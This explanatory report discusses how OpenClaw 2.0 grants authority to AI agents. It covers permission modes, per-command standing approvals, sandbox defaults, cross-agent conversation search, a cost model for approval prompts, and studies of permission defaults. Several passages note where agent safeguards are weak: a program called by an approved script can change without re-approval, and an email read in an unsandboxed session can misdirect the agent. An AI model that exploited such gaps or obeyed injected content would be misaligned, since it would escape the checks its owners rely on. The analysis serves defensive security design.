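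Version 2.0 improved how people grant authority. OpenClaw's release notes, *v2026.8.1* (2026), describe four permission modes for a session: read-only, guarded, workspace and full access. Only administrators can choose full access. An approval can now apply to one exact command in one folder. If that command runs a script, OpenClaw checks that the script has not changed since the owner reviewed it, but a program that the script calls can still change without triggering a new approval request.

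Old sessions keep their previous permissions until someone chooses one of the new modes, so installing the update alone may change little about what an existing assistant can do.

Some other defaults have become stricter, and others looser. Setup now stops a network installation that would be open to anyone without a login, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, which prevents one of the mistakes that Reddit users reported. But a later version, described in OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026), lets agents with session tools read and search other agents' conversations unless the owner has restricted this. If the shop ran one agent for the owner and another for a trainee, the trainee's agent could search the owner's conversations. OpenClaw warned about this in its upgrade notes, but owners who don't read them may miss it.

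In its announcement of 2.0, OpenClaw said it had cut or simplified many settings and moved the rest out of the initial setup so that people could reach a first conversation faster. The sandbox would make that understandable goal harder to reach because it requires separate software and a prepared system image. The standard image also has no network access and lacks Node, which some skills need, so a new owner who asked a sandboxed agent to install a package would see it fail.

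### The case for broad grants

Fortune (2026) quoted a researcher, Shea-Blymyer, who described a fundamental tension in which more access makes an agent both more interesting and more dangerous. Tests of authorisation systems support the first of these claims. On one benchmark, overly strict machine-written policies lowered the share of completed tasks by 14 percentage points.

Interruptions are costly too. Suppose that checking a request takes c dollars' worth of an employee's time, that a share p of requests is harmful, and that the employee notices a share q of the harmful ones. If a harmful action costs h dollars, the check is worthwhile only when

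p × q × h > c

Suppose an employee earns $24 an hour and spends ten seconds checking each request, which costs about 7 cents. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and the employee notices half of those, the check pays for itself only when the harm would exceed about $1,300. Requiring approval for each $40 refund would then waste money, while requiring it for a new bank account for the shop's earnings would be well worth it. If fatigue reduces the share noticed from one half to one tenth, the threshold rises to about $6,700. Adding prompts for minor actions can therefore make prompts for major ones less useful.

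The numbers are invented, and a shop under attack would see far more harmful requests. But by this formula, a user who turns off prompts may be acting reasonably, because someone who reads a request for every file edit loses time each day and may never see an attack.

People can also leave a restricted product for a less restricted one. The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026) argues that employees will connect personal agents to work systems whether or not the company approves. They can click "Allow" on a consent screen, save a password in the agent's browser or create a long-lived key. The article gives no figures and promotes identity controls as the answer, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. But these routes are real, and if a company bans its only approved assistant from reading email, staff may turn to one the company cannot see.

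### One grant per task and safer defaults

These are good arguments against constant prompts but weaker ones for giving an agent unlimited authority, because a user can approve a task once and still grant only narrow authority, as with the refund for order 1042.

Research on phones suggests that people's decisions about permissions depend on the situation. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, followed 131 Android users to find out when they wanted apps to have access to sensitive data. At the time, Android asked users the first time an app needed a permission and reused the answer afterwards. A program that considered the circumstances of each request made only about a quarter as many errors as this method in predicting what users wanted. An agent's circumstances vary even more than an app's, so one answer to "May I send email?"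 is a poor guide to what its owner would want next month. The study did not measure security, and its approach relies on a program to predict the user's wishes, which would be risky if an attacker could influence the circumstances.

OpenClaw 2.0 comes close to granting authority per task for scheduled jobs. The owner approves an exact command once, and the job can then repeat it without further approval. A page lists these standing grants and how often the agent has used each one. If the owner withdraws a grant, the next run needs approval again. A nightly backup would need only one approval unless its command changed. OpenClaw has not published figures on how many prompts this saves or how often owners withdraw a grant.

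There is more evidence for safe defaults, though most of it comes from other software. Only 17% of people looked at Android's permissions, so the other 83% accepted whatever the developer had requested. Malicious macro campaigns almost disappeared after Microsoft changed Office to block macros from the internet by default, even though users could still unblock a file. Neither result shows how OpenClaw's users would respond to a sandbox that was on by default, and some would turn it off the first time a task failed.

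A default sandbox would therefore have to allow common work. It could give the agent one folder and a filtered network connection, and ask the owner only when a task needed more access. OpenClaw has an intermediate mode that sandboxes every session except the owner's main one. Making that the default would leave the main session unrestricted, so an email that the agent reads there could still misdirect it. But it would restrict the agent in group chats, where other people can write to it, without interrupting the owner.
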